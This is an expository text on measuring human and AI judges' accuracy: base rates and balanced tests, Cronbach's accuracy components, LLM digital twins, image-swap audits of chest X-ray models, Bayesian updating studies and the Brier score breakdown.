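This design needs the most patients. The second ward has only ten ill patients, so a version of that ward with a 40% base rate could include only 25 patients. Human judges also need different cases each time, because they may remember the old ones.

The evaluator can instead change the overall base rate, tell the judges the new rate, and check that their probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires. Raising the base rate from 10% to 50% should multiply the odds for every case by 9.

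### How balancing can penalize correct knowledge

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease. A certain sign appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, so the sign has a likelihood ratio of 4. A doctor at the clinic knows from experience that a patient with the sign has only a 31% chance of being ill. To get the most answers right, she will answer "no" for everyone, and she will be right 90% of the time.

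On a balanced test the same policy scores 50%. A program trained on balanced files answers "yes" whenever it detects the sign and scores 80%. That is 30 points more than the doctor scores on this test, but in her clinic the program would still score 80%, ten points less than she does. They detect the sign equally well, and their scores differ only because they assume different base rates.

The balanced test also makes the program's positive diagnoses look more reliable than they will be in use. Of the patients it calls ill, 80% are ill in the test but only 31% in the clinic. Published cases that doctors chose for being unusual create a similar problem, because their mix of diseases is unlike any clinic's.

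Besides telling everyone the test's base rate, the evaluator can make the comparison fairer by asking for probabilities and adjusting them to that rate. If the doctor says 31%, her odds are about 4 to 9. Multiplying them by 9 gives 4 to 1, or 80%, for the balanced test. This assumes that she started from a base rate of 10%, so the evaluator should ask her what rate she used. Even then, a balanced test can only compare how well judges read the evidence. To measure how often they will be right in practice, the evaluator needs a sample with the same mix of patients as the place where they will work.

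### Political orientation from faces

Matching was central to Kosinski (2021), *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, which tested whether a computer can tell people's politics from their faces. The study used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had stated their politics on Facebook or a dating website. Existing face-recognition software turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a regression model learned to separate liberals from conservatives using those numbers. The scores are AUCs, meaning how often the model correctly picked the conservative when given one liberal and one conservative.

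In the United States, white people, older people and men are more likely to be conservative, and all three traits are usually visible in a face. Kosinski therefore recalculated the scores using only pairs of people of the same gender and ethnicity whose ages were within a year of each other.

| Sample | All pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| US dating website | 72% | 68% |
| Canadian dating website | 71% | 68% |
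| UK dating website | 70% | 65% |
| US Facebook | 73% | 71% |

The model kept most of its advantage over guessing after matching on age, gender and ethnicity. The matching was imperfect because software had estimated these traits, but the Facebook result was the same when Kosinski used self-reported age and gender and a research assistant's labels for ethnicity.

The model was therefore using something besides those three traits, though not necessarily the shape of the face. Head angle alone gave 58%, and liberals tended to face the camera more directly. People choose their profile pictures, so the model may have partly detected how they present themselves. A later study, *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, notes that nobody had yet mapped which parts of a photograph such algorithms use.

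Kosinski took his 55% figure for human accuracy from earlier research on other images, and the model had trained on labeled pictures from the same source as the test pictures, so the comparison is weak evidence that computers read faces better than people do. A follow-up, *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023), tested both people and an algorithm on standardized photographs of expressionless faces. After exclusions, it had 5,077 responses from 1,026 raters. Both the algorithm and the people could predict politics to some extent, even with demographics controlled.

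The 72% also applies only to the cases Kosinski chose. He left out about half of the dating website's users, who had called themselves centrists, given another label or said they didn't know. The model would classify a random user less accurately.

### Describing one person by describing the average person

A judge can also score well by using group knowledge when the task is to describe one particular person. In the early 1950s, psychologists measured "empathy" by asking a judge to fill out a questionnaire as someone else would, then comparing the judge's answers with that person's own. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954) showed that this score mixes four things.

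| Component | What the judge has to know |
|---|---|
| Elevation | How high people's answers are on average, over all the questions |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher answers in general |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which questions get higher answers in general |
| Differential accuracy | Who answers a particular question higher or lower than the other three components would suggest |

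Any answer is the sum of an overall average, the person's usual difference from that average, the question's usual difference from it, and a remainder. The judge's prediction can be split in the same way. Cronbach proved that the judge's average squared error equals the sum of the average squared errors in the four parts.

Stereotype accuracy requires no knowledge of any individual. Cronbach illustrated this with eight job candidates at Cornell University who interviewed one another and predicted how each partner would describe the interview. Their predictions of which questions would get higher answers correlated with the truth at a little over 0.7 on average. The correlations for differential accuracy were generally low but positive. Cronbach says that eight people are too few to generalize from.

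He also describes a study by Lorge and Diamond in which judges estimated how many people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated 0.73 with the truth and the worst judges' 0.56. After both groups learned the difficulty of a few items, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.73. Most of the best judges' lead had come from knowing roughly what share of people pass such items.

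Psychologists now often distinguish normative accuracy, how well a description fits the average person, from distinctive accuracy, how well it captures how someone differs from the average. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, explain the distinction with a judge called Paige and a man called Tyler. Suppose, on a seven-point scale, the average person scores 6 for friendly, 5 for outgoing, 2 for careless and 3 for shy, while Tyler scores 5, 5, 3 and 4. Paige has never met Tyler and gives him the average person's scores, yet her description has a correlation of 0.95 with his actual scores.

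A friend who describes Tyler as 5, 6, 3 and 5 gets a correlation of only 0.90, despite having noticed that he is less friendly, more careless and shyer than most people. If we subtract the average person's ratings from every description, the friend's correlation is still 0.90, but Paige's description becomes four zeros, which contain no information about Tyler.

A judge can score well on normative accuracy by assuming, out of ignorance, that someone is typical, or by noticing that they really are. Tissera and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't separate the two cases. People generally show less distinctive than normative accuracy, but the balance depends on what researchers ask them to do. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, a one-sentence instruction to be accurate raised distinctive accuracy and lowered normative accuracy, so a single line of instructions could change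 a human baseline.

Cronbach also worked out when a judge with real insight will do worse than one with none. Suppose pupils' IQs have a standard deviation of 16 points, and a teacher's estimates have a correlation of 0.40 with them. If the estimates have a standard deviation of s and the right average, the mean squared error is:

s² + 16² − 2 × 0.40 × 16 × s

A teacher whose estimates vary as much as the real IQs (s = 16) has a typical error of 17.5 points. Someone who calls every pupil average (s = 0) has a typical error of 16. The teacher would do best with s = 0.40 × 16 = 6.4, which reduces the error to 14.7. Cronbach concluded that judges with poor information should treat people as nearly alike. A judge can therefore be less accurate than the population average and still know something about individuals, so evaluators need to score accuracy and knowledge of individuals separately.

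### Language models that predict one person's answers

Several companies now sell "digital twins", language models that receive information about a person and answer questions as that person would. Two early studies reported that twins were 85% and 88% as accurate as people repeating their own earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared twins with versions of the same model given less information. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people and their twins. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale.

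| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

All those answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than demographics did, but they did help to tell people apart. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. So is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but it correctly predicts who will give the higher answer.

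In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested four sets of published models against a simpler rule that predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging other people's answers to it. One set was the twins from Peng and colleagues. The last column below is the squared correlation between predictions and answers after subtracting the average human answer from both.

| Dataset | Language model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual differences explained |
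|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, a US survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, a US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The rule won every time, which also changes how to interpret the earlier 88%. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that study, the twins were 89.0% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, while the average answer was 92.6% as accurate.

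The models did use some of what they knew about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the people in each of Peng's studies, the 4.4% fell below 0.04%. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation around the average answer persisted, so most of it was not noise. Nearly all of this persistent variation was specific to particular questions. Cronbach called accuracy in predicting this part differential accuracy. The model captured about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%.

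The average-answer rule arguably has an unfair advantage, because it uses human answers to the question being predicted and the models usually do not. This matters to a company that wants to replace a survey, since it won't have those answers, but it matters less for a claim that a model understands individuals, because the rule uses no information about the person whose answer it predicts.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same gap in other models. Correlations across one person's answers were medium to large, as they would be for Paige, but correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30.

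Newer models have made modest progress. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to predict the exact answers of 500 people in a Dutch survey panel. GPT-5.4 was right 47.8% of the time with no information about the person. With 34 background facts, the models scored between 48.6% and 51.5%, and when relevant earlier answers were added, the best model reached 53.6%. The models did best on people with common patterns of answers and on questions that most people answer alike, so a test of typical people would overstate their accuracy.

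Models can also be poor at predicting how groups answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models only demographic facts, so it tested base-rate knowledge. Its main baseline was a lookup table that predicted the most common answer among people with the same demographics, using respondents outside the test set. On US social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model tied with it, while a regression on the same facts reached 62.2%. On values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the models scored 11 to 22 percentage points lower.

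The models exaggerated how much demographics determine opinions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The models were also wrong about which group held a view most strongly in half of the US comparisons and most of the international ones. Some of the divisions they showed barely exist among real people.

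Training a model on human answers helps most with questions that were in the training data. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work by Kim and Lee in which a model trained on a US survey predicted people's missing answers well, but did less well on questions nobody had been asked. Ahn and colleagues found a sharper drop in a model trained on 170 social science experiments. The model explained 7.6% of individual differences in those experiments and 0.7% in 40 new ones.

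A model can still be superhuman at predicting the average. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) makes such a claim in its title. Stereotype accuracy is the right measure for that claim because a social norm is a fact about people in general.

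## Changing the evidence and measuring the response

An evaluator needs more than a no-evidence baseline and a well-chosen set of cases to learn what a particular model did with the evidence it received. The evaluator can test this with an evidence intervention, which keeps the question the same and changes the evidence to see whether the answer changes. If a model says "pneumonia" for a patient's X-ray, and usually says the same when that X-ray is replaced with a healthy person's, the X-rays have little effect on its answers.

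| Change to the evidence | What a judge who reads the evidence should do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Do much worse, or decline to answer | The result depends on the model's default answer when something is missing |
| Hide the decisive part | Change more answers than after losing an irrelevant part of the same size | Other parts may contain the same information |
| Swap in a case with the same outcome | Keep the answer | A judge who ignores the evidence also keeps the answer |
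| Swap in a case with the opposite outcome | Change the answer | The two cases differ in other ways as well |
| Edit one decisive fact | Change the answer | Realistic edits are hard to make |

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) uses every method in the table except editing. It audits eight AI systems. Five take both an X-ray and a question, two are language models that receive only the question, and one is a simple classifier that receives only the X-ray. Of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions, 1,852 ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a radiology report describes the X-ray accurately.

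For each of the 1,852 questions about findings, the researchers replaced the X-ray with one from another patient with the same label ("present" or "absent"), and separately with one from a patient with the opposite label. They then calculated two rates for the questions that a system had originally answered correctly. The unrelated-image answer rate is the share of those answers that stayed the same after the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate is the share that changed after the opposite-label swap. A perfect reader of X-rays would score 100% on both.

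A high flip rate alone proves little, because a system that answered at random would change half its answers after any swap. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore subtract the changes that happen when the label stays the same:

swap difference = opposite-label flip rate − (100% − unrelated-image answer rate)

Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, originally answered 1,150 of these questions correctly. It changed 48.4% of those answers after the opposite-label swap and 25.7% after the same-label swap, so its swap difference is 22.7 points.

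This number also measures how well Qwen read the replacement X-rays. An answer that stays the same after a same-label swap, or changes after an opposite-label swap, is correct for the new X-ray. Qwen was right about 74.3% of one set of replacements and 48.4% of the other. Each question has one replacement with the finding and one without it, so the two percentages add up to the same total as Qwen's sensitivity and specificity on the replacements. Subtracting 100 from that total gives 22.7, so the swap difference equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the score Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts.

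LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, gave only "yes" answers. It changed none of its correct answers after either the same-label or the opposite-label swap, so its swap difference is 0 − 0 = 0. Its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%, which also gives zero. Any system that gives the same answer for every image will score zero, however common the finding is in the test.

| System | What it received | Accuracy | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | Swap difference |
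|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier | X-ray | 72.2% | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
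| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Accuracy covers all the questions a system answered, but the classifier could answer only the 1,852 about findings. Gemma's swap difference is slightly smaller than subtracting the accuracies would give because it excludes questions that Gemma declined to answer in one of the conditions.

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the systems into three groups. They classified the top four in the table as using the image, because those systems' answers tend to follow the label. They classified LLaVA-Med and the two language models as ignoring the image, and Mistral as unstable, because it changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. They had fixed the sorting rule before running the opposite-label swap, and each system stayed in its original group when they applied the rule to 1,380 questions from a second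 hospital.

Accuracy would not have revealed these groups. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no X-rays, was only 3 points less accurate than MedGemma-1.5-4B, which used them. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4-26B, because it nearly always answers "yes". A fairer comparison uses the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the X-ray and averages sensitivity and specificity, so that a constant answer scores 50%. On that measure, Gemma-4-26B scored 10.4 points higher than the text-only model.

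The averages also hide large differences between findings. The four systems that use the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) after the opposite-label swap. For atelectasis (partial lung collapse), three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. A system can therefore use the X-ray for one finding and give a stock answer for another, so evaluators should report swap results for each finding.

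Two radiologists answered questions about 200 of the X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without it. They were right 86.0% and 82.0% of the time, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw sharper images than the systems did (512 pixels on a side instead of 224), which may explain part of their lead. They and a third radiologist also read 80 X-rays that all showed the finding. The three scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes". If the researchers had published only the second comparison, a model that ignores X-rays would have appeared superhuman at reading them.

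A positive swap difference shows that a system's answers depend on the image, but not that they depend on the disease. The researchers matched the replacement X-rays on only one label, so they could differ in other diseases, in visible tubes and wires, or in how they were taken. Hospitals often use portable machines for very sick patients, and those X-rays show the chest from a different direction. A system could rely on the direction instead of the finding, much as the networks that Zech and colleagues studied could recognize the hospital. On the 680 questions where all three X-rays had the same view, the swap differences of the four image-using systems were lower but still between 16.1 and 33.5. Direction therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though tubes or other diseases might.

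### Hiding part of the X-ray, or all of it

For 452 questions, a radiologist had marked the region of the X-ray that showed the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues covered that region with a black rectangle and counted how many correct answers changed. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5%, Gemma 29.8% and Qwen 17.5%. Because a black rectangle might confuse a model wherever it appears, the researchers also covered a region of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position in the chest. MedGemma then changed 15.3%, Gemma 9.6% and Qwen 13.5%. The three models therefore depended on the marked region, but Qwen only slightly.

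The most accurate system in the audit, the X-ray classifier, changed only 6.3% of its answers when the rectangle covered the marked region. Its only input is the X-ray, so the rest of the picture must have contained enough evidence for most of its answers to stay the same. A system that rarely changes its answers when part of an image is hidden has therefore given only weak evidence that it ignores the image.

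The radiologists' responses support the same conclusion. On 100 X-rays that showed the finding, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers when the rectangle covered the marked region, and the other changed 13.3%. The three models changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. Without the radiologists' figures, an evaluator might have concluded from the models' low rates that the models mostly guess. One radiologist judged that only 50 of the 100 marked regions covered the main location of the finding, so the rectangles often left important evidence visible.

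The results of removing the X-ray completely were even harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, Gemma usually declined to answer, often with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Whenever Gemma, Qwen or MedGemma-1.5-4B did answer a question about a finding, they answered "no". Their accuracy with the cat was therefore the share of answered questions whose correct answer was "no". On a test where 90% of the answers are "no", these models would have scored 90% with the cat photograph, and an evaluator could have wrongly concluded that they never used the X-rays.

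### Evidence from larger models and real patients

Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, although swaps would work on them too because they require only a system's answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested several such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on multiple-choice case challenges from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases and from 86.6% to 82.9% on *JAMA* cases. Much of the remaining accuracy may come from legitimate diagnosis based on the histories in the text.

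The researchers therefore picked 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on them with the images and 37.7% without, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the right response.

Gu and colleagues traced the extra 18 points to the answer options by replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the image then fell to 20%, which is chance, while its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%. Its earlier guesses had evidently depended on which wrong answers the question writers had put beside the right one, and without that clue it needed the image to beat chance.

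Finally, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images with answers instead of interpreting the images, but acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder.

The same figures are good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would have repeated its old answers, so if it got 83.3% right on the original versions, it could have scored at most 16.7% on the new ones. GPT-5 scored 51.7% on the new versions, so it must have answered both versions correctly for at least 35% of the questions (83.3 + 51.7 − 100), which required changing its answer when the picture changed. To judge the remaining errors, an evaluator would need to know how many repeated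 the old answer and how many were new mistakes.

*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models use images. It uses 5,620 consultations from a Chinese online hospital in which patients had uploaded pictures, such as photographs of symptoms or laboratory reports. A model reads the conversation up to a difficult point and writes the doctor's next reply, so there are no answer options to exploit. Another model then grades the reply against criteria that physicians had revised for that case. Without the patients' images, the leading models scored between 23 and 35. Adding the images raised their scores by 14 to 20 points, while models specialized for medicine gained less than 6.

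Zhou and colleagues kept only moments at which an AI model judged the images necessary for a good reply, so the gain would be smaller in ordinary consultations. The gain also does not show that models read the images better than doctors. On a sample of 200 cases, the best model scored 50.7, and the replies doctors originally sent under time pressure scored 50.3. Doctors who had plenty of time and reference books scored 60.1.

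These results are compatible with the X-ray audit. How much a model uses an image depends on the model and on whether the test gives it an easier way to answer, so evaluators have to repeat the intervention for each new pairing of model and test.

*Mirage Probes* proposes that models have two ways to answer a question about an image without using the image. A model may rely on the question's wording alone, or it may construct an internal representation of a nonexistent image and answer as if it had seen it. The researchers labeled a response a likely mirage if it barely changed when the image was removed, and genuine if removing the image made the model reply that it couldn't answer. Simple classifiers given only the model's internal activity distinguished mirage from genuine responses 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were most accurate on a radiology test whose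 questions contain few verbal clues, and the researchers suspect that models invent images there because the wording offers so little help.

They call the two-part explanation a hypothesis, and their evidence is a correlation in two open models. The labels are also doubtful, since a model that gives the same answer with and without the image may have guessed correctly the first time and read the image correctly the second. Swapping in an image with the opposite label avoids this problem, because an answer based on the question's wording or on an imagined picture would not change when the real image did. If the hypothesis is right, rewriting questions to remove verbal clues will not stop models from inventing images.

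### Broken legs as test items

Meehl's broken-leg example suggests how to use edits. The evaluator starts with a case for which the usual answer is right, then adds one rare fact that should overturn it. Suppose a model diagnoses appendicitis in a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The evaluator then adds to the file that a surgeon removed the patient's appendix ten years ago. If the model still diagnoses appendicitis, it has recognized a familiar pattern and missed the fact that nearly rules out that diagnosis.

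The added fact has to be strong enough to overturn the usual answer. If that answer has a probability of 95%, the odds in its favor are 19 to 1, so the added fact must be more than 19 times as probable when the answer is wrong as when it is right. With weaker evidence, a good judge should become less confident but keep the usual answer.

Each item also needs a version with a rare but irrelevant fact, such as that the patient has had their tonsils removed. Without these versions, a model that treats every odd detail as decisive would get a perfect score, even though clinicians did worse than formulas because they saw too many exceptions. Suppose one model changes its answer for 45 of 50 decisive facts and 30 of 50 irrelevant ones, while another changes it for 35 and 5. The first model catches more real exceptions, but the difference between its two rates is only 90% − 60% = 30 points, compared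 with 70% − 10% = 60 points for the second.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built visual items of this kind by altering pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a bird, a fourth stripe to an Adidas-style logo or an extra row to a chessboard. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered pictures and about 1% on the three-legged birds.

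Of all the models' answers about the altered pictures, 75.70% matched the usual fact, which is about nine in ten of the wrong ones. Poor counting would have produced a variety of wrong numbers. Correct answers about normal pictures don't show that the models can count, since anyone who knows that birds have two legs can answer correctly about a normal bird without counting. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the altered pictures, accuracy rose by 21 points, which suggests that familiar surroundings had prompted the usual answer. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

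On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote longer reasoning, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are too old to describe current systems. An evaluator can still use the same design but should make new pictures from scratch, because the published ones may now be in training data.

### Whether the answer changes by the right amount

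A model can change its answer in the right direction and still give the evidence too much or too little weight. Evaluators can measure this if the model states a probability before and after it sees the evidence. Taking logarithms of both sides of Bayes' rule gives:

log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds) = log(likelihood ratio)

The left side is how far the judge moved, and the right side is how far the evidence justified moving. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 10% had the condition and a reader's "yes" had a likelihood ratio of 5.3. Its natural logarithm is 1.67. Here is how four judges might respond to learning of the "yes":

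| Judge | Before | After | Change in log odds | Share of the justified change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| Underreacts | 10% | 20% | 0.81 | 48% |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 10% | 37% | 1.67 | 100% |
| Overreacts | 10% | 70% | 3.04 | 182% |

Log odds are better than percentage points here because the justified change in log odds does not depend on the starting probability. The same "yes" should move someone who starts at 10% up by 27 points and someone who starts at 50% up by 34, but both changes are 1.67 in log odds. This lets an evaluator compare a model with human experts even when they start from different base rates.

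To apply this measure, the evaluator needs the likelihood ratio. The evaluator can easily calculate it for a laboratory test of known accuracy, and researchers have compared physicians' estimates before and after test results in this way. Nobody knows the likelihood ratio for most other evidence, such as a news report or a paragraph in a patient's file.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) calculated likelihood ratios from the models' own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so the researchers could measure the probability a model assigned to a piece of evidence given each of two competing answers. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is how much the model's log odds should change if it is consistent with its own probabilities. They compared this expected change with the actual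 change after the model saw the evidence, over 6,460 combinations of evidence, conversation and pairs of answers. The correlation between the expected and actual changes is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

The correlation was positive for every model and generally higher for larger ones. In the Qwen 2.5 family, for example, it rose from 0.67 for a model with 3 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 15 billion. But a correlation shows only whether bigger changes go with stronger evidence, and a model whose changes were all half the right size would still have a perfect correlation. The researchers therefore also fitted a line to the changes. For the models they list, its slope was between 0.30 and 0.48, so the models typically moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods required. A slope of 0.48 corresponds to the judge in the table who goes from 10% to 20%.

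The study covered only small models trained to predict text, with no further training as assistants. Imran and colleagues also doubt whether the probability of a string of words is a good measure of what a model believes, and they could not fully explain why the changes were so small.

Igoe and colleagues showed models up to 16 experimental results about a biological hypothesis and judged the size of each change in a model's probability by whether the hypothesis turned out to be true. If a model multiplies its odds by 10 after seeing a result, the real odds that the hypothesis is true should be 10 times as high as after a result that barely changed the model's odds. The researchers sorted the changes by size and, among those that started from similar probabilities, compared how often the hypothesis was true.

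The models' probabilities moved in the right direction on average, but all of the models moved them too far. Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, did worst, with changes about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. For example, if it raised a probability from 10% to 37%, it should have raised it only to about 12%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also overreacted, though less. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to state accurate probabilities did best, with changes about 12% too large.

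Part of this overreaction comes from the method. A model may give slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice. These random changes are unrelated to the truth, so they make the model's real responses look exaggerated. Averaging several answers at each step would reduce the problem.

Both papers report slopes below 1, but the slopes mean opposite things. Imran and colleagues measure how much a model moves for each unit of justified change, so a low slope means underreaction. Igoe and colleagues measure how much change the outcomes justify for each unit the model moves, so a low slope means overreaction. The papers also tested different models against different standards, so their results neither contradict each other nor settle whether language models in general give evidence too much weight or too little.

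A good overall score doesn't guarantee that a model changes its probabilities by the right amount. Another trained version of Qwen3 had the best Brier score that Igoe and colleagues measured, 0.177, yet its changes were more than twice as large as they should have been. It also gave more weight to results that came early in the sequence, although the order in which a model sees fixed evidence should not affect its conclusion. Even without knowing any outcomes, an evaluator can check for order effects by shuffling the evidence and asking again.

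### Unnatural inputs and coherent mistakes

Altered cases can be unlike anything a model will meet in practice. Hospitals don't send radiologists X-rays with black rectangles on them, so a model that changes its answer may be reacting to the strange picture instead of the missing evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues accept this as a limitation of their audit. The problem is serious for removal and hiding, and covering an irrelevant region corrects for only part of it. It matters less for their swaps, because each replacement is a real X-ray and the question includes no information about the patient except the finding.

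The more text a case includes, the more likely a swap is to contradict it. Suppose a file describes a 70-year-old smoker with a persistent cough, and the evaluator replaces his X-ray with that of a healthy 25-year-old. A careful doctor might suspect a mix-up or give more weight to the history, so a model that keeps its diagnosis may be weighing all the evidence sensibly. An evaluator can reduce such conflicts by matching the replacement on age, sex and symptoms, or can have experts answer the altered cases too. If the experts also keep the original diagnosis, the case is a poor test of whether a model uses the X-ray.

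Lotfinia and colleagues also suggest editing an X-ray to remove only the finding. That would also prevent a model from relying on tubes or the direction of the picture. But the editing software might leave traces that a model could learn to respond to. The evaluator can test for this by running the software on other X-rays without removing the finding and checking that the model's answers stay the same.

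Another objection is that a judge can update coherently and still be wrong. Suppose a model believes that a certain shadow is eight times as common in patients with a disease as in those without it, when it is equally common in both. On seeing the shadow, the model goes from 10% to 47%, as Bayes' rule requires given its belief. It would score perfectly on the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, and its answer would change whenever an evaluator added or removed the shadow. But the right answer is still 10%, because the shadow is not evidence either way.

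Only outcomes can expose this kind of mistake. The method that Igoe and colleagues used would show that patients whose probability the model had raised because of the shadow were ill no more often than the rest. But the method needs a lot of data. For this analysis they used 256 hypotheses in each of three fields of biology and asked every model for a new probability after each of 16 results, which gives more than 12,000 changes per model.

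## Calibration analysis and the breakdown of scores

Evaluators often have only a record of the probabilities each judge stated and the outcome of each case, and can't alter the evidence and test the judges again. From that record, they can still work out how much of a judge's score comes from separating cases that turned out differently and how much comes from calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occurred.

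### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is the average of −log p for events that happened and −log(1 − p) for events that did not, using natural logarithms. Lower is better for both scores.

Both scores are proper, meaning that judges cannot improve their expected score by stating anything other than their best estimate (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*). Scoring by the absolute gap between p and y is not proper. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of disease, her expected gap is 0.18 if she says 10% but only 0.10 if she says 0%, so she can expect to score better by exaggerating.

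The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens after a judge gave it a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, the Brier penalty rises from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. At 0%, the log penalty is infinite.

A proper score rewards honesty on average, but exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning a contest. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5%. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.0495, yet 95% of the time she beats a rival who honestly reports 5%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, suspect that this incentive explains why the best forecasters in a US intelligence tournament became overconfident in the last days before questions closed.

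### Murphy's breakdown

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote about Finley's tornado forecasts, published a way to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To derive it, sort the cases by the probability the judge stated. Suppose the judge said p_k for a share w_k of the cases, and the event happened in a fraction q_k of those. Within that group, the average Brier score is (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k), the formula behind Recht's objection to scoring by averages. Averaging over all the groups gives:

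Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k)

The first sum is the reliability term. Despite its name, a high value is bad, because it measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The other sum measures how mixed the outcomes still are within the groups. If b is the base rate for the whole test, then Σ w_k q_k = b, and so:

Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k) = b(1 − b) − Σ w_k (q_k − b)²

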